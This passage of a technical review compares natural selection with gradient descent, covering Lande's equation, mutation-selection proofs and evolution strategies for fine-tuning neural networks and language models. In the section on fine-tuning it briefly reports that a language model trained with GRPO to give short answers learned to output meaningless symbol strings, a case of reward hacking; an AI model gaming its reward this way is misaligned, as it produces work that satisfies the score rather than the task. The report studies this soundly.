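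Vanchurin derives the same metric differently. He starts with the most random (maximum-entropy) distribution of genotypes that has a given mean and a given average squared distance from it. This is a normal distribution that spreads equally in all directions when distance is measured with the chosen metric. Its covariance matrix is therefore the inverse of the metric, up to scale, so Lande's equation becomes steepest ascent. This is consistent, but requiring equal spread in every direction under the metric nearly amounts to defining the metric as the inverse of the covariance. The argument also doesn't establish whether either matrix matches the fitness surface.

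Vanchurin supposes that the metric is a power $a$ of the covariance matrix of the noise in the fitness gradient. The process resembles SGD when $a = 0$, natural gradient descent when $a = 1$, and roughly Adam when $a = 1/2$. Measuring this noise in a biological population could show which power, if any, fits evolution, but nobody has done so.

### How well G predicts evolution

The most direct test is to estimate $G$, apply known selection for a few generations, and compare the predicted and observed responses. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* reports successful predictions for the plant *Brassica rapa*. In *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, by contrast, size changed less than predicted, with no overlap between the predicted and observed ranges, and age at maturity changed in the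 wrong direction.

Over longer periods, biologists usually cannot know past selection gradients, so they ask instead whether populations have diverged most in the traits with the most genetic variation. To compare traits, they use evolvability, the additive genetic variance divided by the square of the trait's mean.

Opedal, Armbruster and colleagues (2022), in *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations*, found that a trait with 10 percent more evolvability had diverged about 10 percent more. About 81 percent of populations had diverged in directions of above-average evolvability. Evolvability, geographic distance and the number of populations sampled together explained 37 percent of the variation in divergence, and separating floral traits from traits such as leaf size raised this only to 40 percent. The team also compared 40 G matrices with matrices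 of divergence among populations. Within a typical comparison, evolvability explained 65 to 74 percent of the variation in divergence, depending on how they chose the combinations of traits.

The pattern extends much further back in time. *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection* (Holstad, Voje and colleagues) found it in fossil and living groups, though more weakly among species than among populations. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* compared 43 families of flies that have been diverging for 185 million years. Wing shape had diverged most in the directions in which mutation produces the most variation (correlation 0.89).

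This is surprising, because typical amounts of genetic variation should not constrain evolution for long. *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* combines a typical evolvability of 0.1 percent with a typical selection gradient, where a 1 percent increase in the trait raises fitness by 0.9 percent. The trait then grows by 0.09 percent per generation and doubles in 770 generations. Populations should therefore have had ample time to reach their best trait values, even by a slow route, and $G$ should no longer matter.

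Holstad and colleagues suggest that the best trait values keep shifting quickly, so populations are always catching up and get further in the directions in which they vary more. Cai (2026) proposes in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* that selection on wing size alone could explain the fly data. In simulations of 20 populations over 20,000 generations, strong selection on size slowed the divergence of wing shape about a hundredfold, but divergence still followed the pattern of mutation. The slowdown occurred because most mutations that change shape also change size. Relative to the variance that new mutations add, wing size in real fruit flies has about a fifth as much genetic variance as a typical shape trait, which fits strong selection on size. But real genetic variation is spread over more directions than in any of Cai's simulations,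 so selection on size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These comparisons support $G$ as a statistical predictor, but they are weak evidence for gradient ascent. Random drift alone would produce the same alignment, because each generation it adds covariance among separate populations equal to $G$ divided by the effective population size. The alignment may also arise because long-standing selection shaped both $G$ and the course of divergence, rather than because $G$ directed divergence.

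### Where the equation breaks down

Lande's equation gives the change over one generation. Applying it over longer periods requires knowing how $G$ changes, which the equation does not include. Selection uses up variation, mutation adds it, and recombination rearranges it. *Evolvability and constraint in the evolution of three‐dimensional flower morphology* calls the stability of $G$ largely unresolved, while noting growing evidence that its broad structure can last. The size of $G$ is less dependable. Zijmers, Abson and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of additive genetic variation vary substantially between species*, compiled 1,852 estimates of evolvability and found large differences between species, with plants well above animals, so it is risky to substitute one species' $G$ matrix for another's.

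Lande's equation can be wrong even over one generation if the trait is not normally distributed. Suppose fitness is $1-0.1z^2$, so the best trait value is 0. In a population that reproduces by exact copying, 80 percent of individuals have the value −0.5 and 20 percent have the value 2. The mean is 0, and shifting the whole population either way would lower mean fitness, so the gradient is zero and Lande's equation predicts no change. But the rarer type has a fitness of only 0.6, compared with 0.975 for the other, so selection removes many of the rare individuals and the mean moves to −0.17. Mean fitness rises from 0.900 to 0.925 even though the mean trait value has moved away from the best one.

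Normality is difficult to check because the genetic part of the trait must also be normally distributed, and nobody can observe that part directly, as Houchmandzadeh (2013) points out in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*. He derives an alternative that works for any distribution of genotypes but requires a Gaussian fitness function.

Frequency dependence changes the equation itself. If an individual's fitness also depends on the population's average, Lande's 1976 paper gives

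$$\Delta\bar z = V_A\left[\frac{d\ln\bar W}{d\bar z} - \frac{1}{\bar W}\int p(z)\,\frac{\partial W(z)}{\partial\bar z}\,dz\right].$$

The subtracted term is the average effect on individuals' fitness of changing the population mean. Removing it leaves the advantage an individual gets from differing from the others, which is what selection follows in the prisoner's dilemma. The original equation still holds when the effects on different individuals cancel, for instance when any two competitors harm each other equally. They do not cancel when larger animals win fights over food or mates. As average size increases, an animal of any given size loses more fights, so the integral is negative and selection pushes size past the point where mean fitness is highest. Lande notes that in some cases this never stops, and the population may evolve until it dies out.

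## Mutation and selection as gradient descent in the limit of small mutations

Lande's equation describes selection on variation that a population already has. Other results concern a process that starts with a single genotype or network, adds a small random mutation, and keeps or discards the mutant. On average over many trials, the genotype or network moves along the gradient, although the process never calculates it. The proofs use different rules for keeping mutants, and the rule determines how closely the process matches gradient descent.

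### How rejecting mutations produces a gradient

Whitelam and colleagues add normally distributed mutations of typical size $\sigma$ to a network's parameters and keep a harmful one with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$. This is the Metropolis rule, which physicists use to simulate particles. The published proof follows the probability of every possible network over time, but a shorter derivation gives the same average step.

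Take a mutation $\epsilon$ and its mirror image $-\epsilon$, which are equally likely. Over a short distance the loss is nearly straight, so if $\epsilon$ raises it by $\delta = \epsilon\cdot\nabla U$, then $-\epsilon$ lowers it by $\delta$. The scheme always keeps $-\epsilon$, and it keeps $\epsilon$ with a probability of about $1-\beta\delta$. The average movement from the pair is

$$\tfrac12\big[-\epsilon + (1-\beta\delta)\,\epsilon\big] = -\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\epsilon\,(\epsilon\cdot\nabla U).$$

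Because parameters mutate independently, averaging over all mutations gives the expected gradient step, $-(\beta\sigma^2/2)\nabla U$. The approximation requires $\beta\delta$ to be small. On a constant slope of 2, with $\beta = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the formula predicts an average movement of 0.001 per trial; the exact value is 0.00086. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the error is less than 2 percent.

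Each trial also moves every parameter at random, with a variance of about $\sigma^2$. The average step is also proportional to $\sigma^2$, so smaller mutations do not make a run less noisy relative to its progress. In a bowl-shaped loss with $N$ parameters, the average loss settles $N/(2\beta)$ above the minimum, whatever the mutation size. In SGD, by contrast, lowering the learning rate brings the loss closer to the minimum.

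Whitelam and colleagues conclude that the average over many independent runs follows gradient descent without noise. This is a good approximation while the runs stay close together. But the average parameter moves according to the average of the slopes at all the runs' positions, which can differ from the slope at the average position. For example, the loss $(x^2-1)^2$ has minima at −1 and 1. Gradient descent in small steps from 0.1 ends at 1. The noisy runs eventually cross back and forth and spend equal time around each minimum, so their average approaches 0, the local maximum between them.

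If $\beta$ is infinite, the scheme keeps only mutations that do not raise the loss, so it keeps the downhill member of each mirrored pair and rejects the other. The average step is in the direction of steepest descent, and its length is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$, however steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues call this clipped gradient descent, although clipping normally shortens only the longest steps.

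In this version, mutations a tenth as large require only ten times as many trials to cover the same distance, compared with a hundred times as many when $\beta$ is finite. The random scatter also shrinks relative to the progress, so a single run approaches the gradient path and averaging over runs is unnecessary.

### Tests on small networks

The first test trained a network with 30 hidden units and 90 parameters to fit one cycle of a sine wave from 1,000 points. The scheme used mutations of size about 0.0000025 and accepted only those that did not raise the loss. Each run took 10 million trials, compared with a million steps for gradient descent. The average of 1,000 runs closely followed gradient descent in nearly every parameter, though the largest parameters differed somewhat.

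Averaging 100 runs of a deeper network, with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, also produced essentially the same network as gradient descent. With mutations a thousand times larger, the correspondence no longer held. In general, Whitelam and colleagues found a range of mutation sizes in which a network still learns but no longer follows gradient descent. With mutations above that range, it stops learning.

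The third test used 256 hidden units and a finite $\beta$ of 1,000. Individual runs barely resembled gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs did resemble it, apart from a gap in the loss early in training that shrank with smaller mutations.

Even when the correspondence holds, a single mutation carries little information about the gradient. In the network with 7,489 parameters, a typical accepted mutation moves about $0.8\sigma$ downhill but is about $87\sigma$ long, so it is almost at right angles to the gradient. On a straight slope, the total downhill movement exceeds the total sideways movement only after about $\pi N$ trials, or roughly 23,500 for this network.

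These tests compared mutation with gradient descent on the full dataset. They therefore support the claim that mutation is equivalent to gradient descent plus independent noise in the limit of small mutations. They don't support the same claim for SGD, because its noise comes from minibatches.

### From population genetics to minibatches

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* starts from the mutational landscape model of Gillespie and Orr, in which a well-adapted population faces a change in its environment. Only a few of the possible mutations are then beneficial, and under broad conditions their advantages are roughly exponentially distributed, so most are small. Each beneficial mutation's probability of being the next to take over the population is proportional to its advantage.

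The paper assumes that organisms carry one copy of each gene, that selection is strong compared with chance ($Ns \gg 1$, where $N$ is the population size and $s$ a typical advantage), and that mutations are rare ($N\mu < 1$, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate at each site). Each mutation then has time to spread according to its own effect on fitness. The paper uses this model to derive a class of algorithms that score random changes one at a time and keep the best, without ever combining several scored changes.

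Its theorem concerns one step of such an algorithm, which draws $N$ random changes from a small ball around the current parameters, scores them all on the same minibatch, and takes the best. As the ball shrinks and $N$ goes to infinity, the chosen change approaches the SGD step on that minibatch. The minibatch loss is nearly linear inside a small ball, so its lowest point there is on the edge, in the direction opposite the gradient. With enough samples, one will land close to that point.

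Because every candidate faces the same minibatch, this limit reproduces SGD's noise as well as its average direction, which is more than Whitelam and colleagues prove. However, the result depends on two assumptions. First, the proof sets the radius of the ball to the length of the SGD step, which depends on the gradient. With a fixed radius, the algorithm would match SGD's direction but not its step length. Second, the theorem compares infinitely many mutants at once, whereas mutations in the biological model are so rare that mutants seldom coexist. The biological model therefore motivates the algorithm but does not justify this second assumption, which is the more important one for the proof.

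The practical obstacle is the number of samples needed. A random direction falls within 30 degrees of the gradient about once in 15 tries with three parameters, once in 3,500 with ten, and once in $10^{31}$ with a hundred. According to the paper, such accuracy is unrealistic with more than a hundred parameters.

Even so, an algorithm that took the best of 20 samples trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognize handwritten digits with more than 60 percent accuracy after 800 steps. The paper's explanation is that many directions are good enough. In its experiments, SGD updates from different minibatches of four images were typically about 80 degrees apart, and so nearly orthogonal.

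But 80 degrees is a close alignment in a space with 9,854 dimensions, where two random directions are rarely more than two degrees from perpendicular. If the minibatch errors are independent, updates 80 degrees apart are each about 65 degrees from the full gradient, while the best of 20 random mutations would typically be about 89 degrees from it. The experiment shows that selecting among a few mutations can train a small network, but it is far from the limit in which the theorem applies.

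*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* also uses the correspondence to generate hypotheses. Biologists associate a flat fitness peak with tolerance of mutations, so the paper proposed that a flat minimum of the loss reflects redundancy in a network, not an ability to generalize. In its tests, networks with flatter minima performed better on corrupted images but no better on digits left out of training. This result comes from experiment and does not follow from the theorem.

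### A proof for almost any selection rule

The Metropolis rule and best-of-$N$ sampling are only two ways to favour better mutants. A more general proof assumes that

- a fixed function $f$ scores every genotype;
- a genotype is a list of continuous numbers whose length never changes;
- mutations are equally likely in every direction;
- mutations are infinitesimally small;
- a parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant, and only one of the two has descendants;
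- there is no recombination.

Selection only has to make a mutant's chance of winning rise with its advantage in $f$. Every mutation has an equally likely counterpart with the same uphill component and the opposite sideways component. The two have the same advantage, so their sideways components cancel on average. A mutation with an uphill component is more likely to win than the equally likely mutation with that component reversed. The average successful mutation therefore points in the direction of the gradient of $f$.

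The proof extends to a larger population if mutations are so rare that each one either takes over or disappears before the next arises. The chance of winning is then the chance of taking over the population, which Haldane showed is about $2s$ for a beneficial mutation in a large population. An equally harmful mutation almost never takes over. If $g$ is the gradient of log fitness, a small mutation $m$ has $s \approx m\cdot g$. Averaging $2s\,m$ over all mutations, with harmful ones counted as zero, gives $\sigma^2 g$, so each new mutation moves the population on average by a gradient step with a learning rate of $\sigma^2$.

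Haldane's formula fails as mutations become infinitesimally small, unless the population grows at the same time. In a population of 1,000, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage takes over about 2 percent of the time. By the standard formula for a finite population, a mutation with a 0.01 percent advantage takes over about 0.11 percent of the time, and one with an equal disadvantage about 0.09 percent. Selection still increases fitness on average, but nearly every mutation spreads or disappears by chance. The Gillespie-Orr condition $Ns \gg 1$ fails in the same limit, because $s$ goes to zero along with the size of the mutation.

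Real populations often carry many mutations at once. Without recombination, two beneficial mutations in different individuals compete, so the success of one depends on the other. Recombination can bring them together in one descendant. Suppose that genes eventually mix throughout the population, that $f$ does not depend on which types are common, and that mutations are too small to alter one another's advantage. Each mutation then spreads or disappears independently of the others, and the sum of those that spread points up the gradient on average.

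This extension is a sketch, not a full proof, and its assumption of mixing rules out the formation of new species. A population spread over a complicated landscape might instead split into groups that climb different slopes. The assumption arguably brings the model closer to SGD, which does not form species either, but it also makes the model less biologically realistic, which weakens any claim about natural selection.

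The assumption of symmetric mutations matters less. If some parameters mutate more than others, the average movement is the gradient multiplied by the covariance matrix of the mutations. For example, in the scheme of Whitelam and colleagues, parameter $i$ gets its own learning rate, $\beta\sigma_i^2/2$. DNA is a bigger problem because it is a string of letters, and a mutation that replaces one letter with another cannot be made infinitesimally small.

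### Noise that moves parameters together

The general proof establishes a match with SGD's average direction but not with its noise. The noise can matter a great deal, as in the earlier case of two parameters that SGD moves in lockstep. Let the parameters be $x$ and $y$, and let two equally common training examples have losses $x+y$ and $-(x+y)$, so the average loss is zero everywhere.

SGD draws one example at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first example lowers both parameters by 0.1 and the second raises both by 0.1. After 100 steps, each parameter has typically moved about 1 from its starting point, but both have moved by the same amount, so $x-y$ has not changed.

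If selection depends on the average loss, every mutation is neutral, and the Metropolis rule accepts them all. With $\sigma = 0.1$, each parameter again typically moves about 1 in 100 trials, but the two move independently, so $x-y$ typically changes by about 1.4. If a region of lower average loss begins where $x$ and $y$ differ by 1, most runs of the mutation process will reach it within those 100 trials, but SGD starting from $x = y$ never will.

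Natural environments vary too, but this supports the equivalence only if each environment lasts long enough. Wet years might favour a high $x+y$ and dry years a low one, as the two examples do. Suppose the process keeps any mutation that is not harmful in the current year. If the weather changes after every mutation, the mirrored mutations $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ are each kept half the time, and the movements of $x$ and $y$ remain uncorrelated. If each kind of weather lasts for 100 mutations, the population moves about $40\sigma$ along the diagonal and only about $7\sigma$ sideways, so $x$ and $y$ move nearly together. The infinite sampling in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* has the same effect, because it tests many mutants on the same minibatch.

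### Step length, and why the direction is no surprise

SGD multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that does not depend on the gradient. Mutation and selection do this only under some rules. The table gives the average movement on a straight slope of steepness $g$.

| Rule | Average movement per round | On a slope twice as steep |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolis rule with small $\beta\sigma g$ | $\beta\sigma^2 g/2$ | Twice as long |
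| Keep any mutation that is not worse | $0.40\,\sigma$ | The same |
| Take the best of 20 mutations | $1.87\,\sigma$ | The same |
| Rare mutations in a large population, with $g$ the slope of log fitness | $\sigma^2 g$ | Twice as long |

In the last row, the learning rate also depends on what counts as a step. The average successful mutation has an uphill component of about $1.25\sigma$ on any slope, but successes are twice as frequent on a slope twice as steep. The learning rate is therefore constant if every new mutation counts as a step, but not if only successful ones do.

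Adam and other practical optimizers also rescale the gradient, so selection can still belong to a broad family of gradient methods despite these differences. But this does not support an equivalence with SGD in particular, and the choice of optimizer affects both how fast a network trains and which solution it reaches.

All four rules move along the gradient because of symmetry. On a straight slope with mutations equally likely in every direction, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step of any rule that uses only scores must point up the gradient, point down it, or be zero. Even a rule that took the second-best of 20 mutations would climb. The same result would hold for almost any local search by trial and error, so it reveals little that is specific to natural selection.

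The general proof therefore establishes that the two processes share an expected direction. Whitelam and colleagues prove a stronger equivalence in the limit, which includes the size of the average step and the noise, but the limiting process is not SGD. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* reaches SGD in the limit, if something else supplies the step length. None of these results gives a shared equation of motion at the finite step sizes engineers use. A gradient step of any length depends only on the slope at its starting point and can land somewhere worse, whereas a selection rule evaluates the mutant where it lands. Large learning rates and minibatch noise also seem to help networks generalize, so taking these limits can remove features that matter in practice.

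### Whether SGD is itself a form of selection

The proofs so far show that selection resembles gradient descent. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* argues the converse, that SGD is a kind of selection. It proposes three conditions for cumulative selection, none of which requires a population: a system's features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and a state lasts about as long as the states just before it.

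The paper illustrates the idea with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Guessing all the letters anew every second would take about $10^{25}$ years to find a given phrase. Finding the letters one at a time, and fixing each once it is right, takes about ten minutes. This search needs only one lock and involves no reproduction.

According to the paper, SGD meets all three conditions. Minibatches make the parameters vary at random. States far from the optimum have large gradients and change quickly, while states near it last longer. A small learning rate keeps each state similar to the one before it. The paper concedes that the gradient biases the variation, but compares this to selective breeding, where people influence which variants arise and the usual conditions for evolution still hold.

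The comparison is weak because a breeder chooses among rival variants, while SGD has none to choose from. Training on all the data at once removes the random variation, so the first condition fails, but the loss still falls. In the combination lock, removing the random variation would stop the search.

The second condition also causes trouble, because a small gradient does not imply a low loss. With the loss $\theta^2/(1+\theta^2)$, the gradient at $\theta = 100$ is about 100,000 times smaller than at $\theta = 0.1$, although the loss is about 100 times higher. Gradient descent therefore stays near $\theta = 100$ far longer than near $\theta = 0.1$. A process that keeps any mutation that does not increase the loss would move away from $\theta = 100$ at the usual average rate of $0.4\sigma$ per trial.

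## Evolution strategies as gradient estimators

*Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) traces evolution strategies (ES) to Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, whose algorithms of the 1960s and 1970s kept the best candidates of each generation and mutated them again. The version that engineers now use on neural networks scores many random perturbations of one parameter vector, moves the vector by their score-weighted average, and then discards all the perturbations. The average estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the objective.

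### The algorithm

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) uses the following loop, where $\theta$ is the current parameter vector (the parent) and $F$ is the score to maximize, such as the reward a robot controller earns in one run.

1. Draw $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$, whose entries are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.
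2. Score each perturbed vector $\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i$ (an offspring), and call the result $F_i$.
3. Move the parent to $\theta' = \theta + \dfrac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_i F_i\,\epsilon_i$.
4. Discard the offspring and start again from $\theta'$.

The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbations, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

To see what step 3 estimates, let $J(\theta)$ be the average score of an offspring. It equals $\int F(z)\,p(z)\,dz$, where $p$ is a normal distribution centred on $\theta$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Lande differentiated the same integral, with fitness in place of $F$. Since $z-\theta = \sigma\epsilon$, his calculation gives

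$$\nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int F(z)\,(z-\theta)\,p(z)\,dz = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big].$$

Step 3 replaces the expectation with an average over $n$ samples, so the expected update is exactly $\alpha\nabla J(\theta)$ for any $\sigma > 0$. $F$ itself need not be continuous or differentiable.

If $F$ is fitness and the learning rate is $\sigma^2/J$, the expected ES step is Lande's equation for traits that offspring inherit completely.

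The size of $\sigma$ determines how much $J$ differs from $F$. Suppose $F(\theta) = -\theta^2 + 0.2\sin 20\theta$, a hill with a fine ripple. At $\theta = 0.94$, where the ripple is steepest, $F$ has a slope of 2.1, so gradient ascent moves away from the top of the hill. With $\sigma = 0.01$, $J$ has a slope of 2.0 at this point, close to the slope of $F$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, smoothing removes the ripple and $J$ has a slope of −1.9, so gradient ascent moves back towards the top.

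### Pairs, baselines and z-scores

The basic estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Take $F(\theta) = 10-\theta^2$ at $\theta = 1$, where the slopes of $F$ and $J$ are both −2, and let $\sigma = 0.1$. An offspring with $\epsilon = 1$ has the value 1.1 and scores 8.79, so it contributes 8.79 / 0.1 = 87.9 to the average. One with $\epsilon = -1$ scores 9.19 and contributes −91.9. The average of the two is −2, the correct slope. But if the second draw is $\epsilon = -0.5$ instead, that offspring contributes −45.5, and the average is about 21. The constant 10 dominates every contribution, although it does not affect the slope.

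Salimans and colleagues therefore scored each perturbation together with its mirror image, a method called antithetic sampling. The pair contributes

$$\epsilon\;\frac{F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)-F(\theta-\sigma\epsilon)}{2\sigma},$$

so anything the two scores share cancels. In the example, this equals $-2\epsilon^2$, which always has the right sign and averages −2.

Another remedy is to subtract the group's average score from each score, as GRPO does with rewards. In the unlucky draw above, this changes the estimate from +21 to about −1.2. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which turns the scores into z-scores. Doubling every score then has no effect, so on a straight slope the expected step is equally long however steep the slope is. Salimans and colleagues used the offspring's ranks instead of their scores, which keeps one extreme score from dominating the step.

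### Natural evolution strategies

Wierstra and colleagues let the algorithm adjust $\sigma$ as well as $\theta$. Following the plain gradient then becomes unstable near a peak. The search can settle there only if $\sigma$ shrinks, but a typical step grows in proportion to $1/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.01, the steps become about a hundred times longer and throw the parameters off the peak again.

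The natural gradient removes this problem. The Fisher information for the mean of a normal distribution is $1/\sigma^2$, so dividing the gradient by it multiplies the step by $\sigma^2$ and makes a typical step proportional to $\sigma$. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) calculates the Fisher matrix exactly and uses samples only to estimate the gradient. By the theorem of Raab and colleagues, a natural-gradient update is also the best approximation to the replicator equation that a normal distribution allows. Salimans and colleagues keep $\sigma$ fixed, so in their algorithm the natural gradient is the plain gradient multiplied by a constant.

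### Early results on neural networks

Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes by spreading the work over 1,440 processors. Each processor had the others' random seeds and could rebuild their perturbations, so they only had to exchange scores. On Atari games, ES used about as much computation as a standard gradient-based method had used in published results. It did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

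The true gradient is unknown in these tasks, so it was unclear how closely ES followed it. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured this on handwritten digit recognition, where backpropagation gives the exact gradient of each minibatch. For a network with about 3.3 million parameters and 10,000 offspring per step, the correlation between the ES step and the exact gradient was only 3.9 percent. After 2,000 steps, ES nevertheless reached 96.99 percent accuracy, compared with 98.69 percent for SGD.

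Zhang and colleagues then ran SGD with enough added noise to lower its correlation with the exact gradient to the same level. Its accuracy curve nearly coincided with that of ES, including the small fluctuations, which came from the minibatches that both runs shared. With small perturbations, ES therefore behaves like SGD plus independent noise. Removing the noise requires many offspring. They estimated that a correlation of 20 percent would be enough to match SGD, and reaching it took about 274,000 offspring per step.

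### A preference for robust parameters

With larger perturbations, the difference between $J$ and $F$ matters. Suppose one peak has a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a distant second peak has a height of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the blurred peaks have heights of 0.98 and 0.60. With $\sigma = 0.2$, they have heights of 0.45 and 0.59, so the broad peak is now higher.

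*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) demonstrated this on two-dimensional landscapes. One was a hill with its summit flattened to a score of zero, leaving a ring of high ground around a hole. With a large $\sigma$, ES placed the parent in the middle of the hole because most of its offspring then landed on the ring, even though the parent's own score there was the lowest possible. Another landscape had a good region next to a gap with a score of zero. ES with a large $\sigma$ crossed the gap only when there was another good region on the far side, while gradient descent with enough momentum crossed in both cases.

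Lehman and colleagues also compared humanoid controllers trained by ES, by a genetic algorithm that kept the best 5 percent of its population, and by TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. The controllers each scored about 6,000 points. After random parameter perturbations of the size used in ES training, the ES controllers retained a significantly larger share of their score than the others. The genetic algorithm was a useful control because it also mutated parameters at random, though its mutations had to be about a ninth as large as those in ES because larger ones too rarely preserved a controller's performance. They note that ordinary evolutionary algorithms can favour robustness too, for example when mutation rates are high, but usually as a side effect.

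### Fine-tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to fine-tune all the parameters of models with billions of parameters, with only 30 offspring per step. For years, researchers had assumed that ES could not handle models of this size. Qiu, Gan and colleagues compared ES with GRPO and with PPO, another gradient-based reinforcement learning method, on Countdown, a task in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Every method had the same number of training evaluations. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of their seven models.

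| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best of PPO and GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers. GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols unless it had a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. ES did not, even without the penalty. They attribute this to ES rewarding a whole neighbourhood of parameter vectors, so that a trick that works at only one point gains little. This is plausible, but the test covered one model and one simple reward. Also, a trick that survives perturbation would raise $J$ as much as a real improvement does.

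The 2025 paper also reported that ES needed fewer training examples than reinforcement learning. The abstract of the later conference version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* does not list this among ES's advantages.

### Low-rank perturbations

A perturbation of a large model contains one random number for each parameter, which makes it slow to score many offspring at once. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method called EGGROLL. Most of a network's parameters belong to matrices, and EGGROLL perturbs each matrix by a rank-one matrix, which is the product of a random column and a random row, or by a sum of a few such products. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-one perturbation takes 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The weighted sum of the perturbations from many offspring can still have full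 rank.

This made training billion-parameter models with large populations about a hundred times faster. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 offspring per step. All its parameters were 8-bit integers, which backpropagation handles poorly.

They also proved that the expected ES update approaches the plain gradient as the number of parameters $d$ grows, provided that the length of the perturbations goes to zero. Nearly every ordinary ES perturbation has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, so $\sigma$ must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt d$. The objective must also be smooth near the parent and meet some other mild conditions. The expected EGGROLL update approaches the plain gradient too, under stricter conditions. The limit may be a poor guide to actual fine-tuning, because with $\sigma = 0.001$ and 7 billion parameters, the perturbations have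 a length of about 84.

EGGROLL weights its perturbations as if they were normally distributed, which low-rank matrices are not. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out what the average update then follows. It is the gradient of the smoothed objective after a filter has weakened its rapidly varying parts. For a wave-shaped component of the objective, the filter multiplies the gradient along each principal direction by

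$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2s^2/r},$$

where $s$ is the frequency of the wave in that direction and $r$ is the rank of the perturbations. Because the factors differ between directions, the filter can turn the update away from the gradient. The filtered update need not be the gradient of any function, and Kaya and Hashemi constructed an objective with a peak from which rank-one updates move away.

In practice, the distortion seems small. It is zero for quadratic objectives, and in two blocks of a Qwen3 0.6B model the average update had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the exact gradient at every rank tested, where 1 means the same direction. For a matrix of width 4,096, rank one adds 0.098 percent to the sampling variance. Replacing mirrored pairs with a baseline calculated from the other offspring made a larger difference, because each direction then needs one score instead of two. In the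 same training time, this change raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 65.9 to 80.0 percent.

### When every offspring is worse

Salimans and colleagues considered it crucial that some offspring score higher than their parent. The formula does not require this, and Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that ES does not need it. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B for 500 steps on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, with 30 offspring per step and $\sigma = 0.001$. They scored every offspring on the same 800 problems and also scored the parent, which ES does not require. At first, a substantial share of the offspring scored higher than the parent. Partway through training this share fell to zero, yet the parent kept improving. The same happened with another language model, OLMo 2 7B, and with a 60,000-parameter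 network trained from scratch to recognize digits.

This can happen on a simple hill. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and its score is minus half the squared distance from the peak. A parent 10 units from the peak scores −50. With $\sigma = 0.05$, every perturbation is about 5 units long and almost at right angles to the direction of the peak. By Pythagoras, each offspring is about $\sqrt{125}$ units from the peak and scores about −62.5. The best of 30 offspring scores about −61.4 and the worst about −63.6.

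Nearly all of the loss is common to the offspring, so subtracting their average score removes it. The remaining differences depend mostly on whether an offspring is displaced slightly towards the peak or away from it. With z-scores and a step size of 0.02, the weighted average moves the parent about 0.019 towards the peak and 0.37 sideways. The sideways movement is small because the offspring's sideways displacements largely cancel. The parent's score rises from −50 to about −49.88, although every offspring scored more than 11 points below the parent.

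Dailey and colleagues tested each part of this explanation on their language models. They scored perturbations in 300 random directions, at several distances, from saved versions of the model. In the original model, the average score hardly changed with distance. After 100 training steps, larger perturbations consistently lowered the average score. Even so, a direction's scores at short and long distances were correlated in most cases, so an offspring that scored relatively well far from the parent tended to lie in a direction that also scored relatively well close to it.

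They also replaced the average with the single best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to the length of a normal ES step. The model still improved, but significantly less. In the 10,000-parameter example, a step of the same length towards the best offspring moves about 0.007 towards the peak, compared with 0.019 for the average. The best perturbation points only slightly more towards the peak than the others, and nothing cancels its sideways part, so the gain in score is almost zero.

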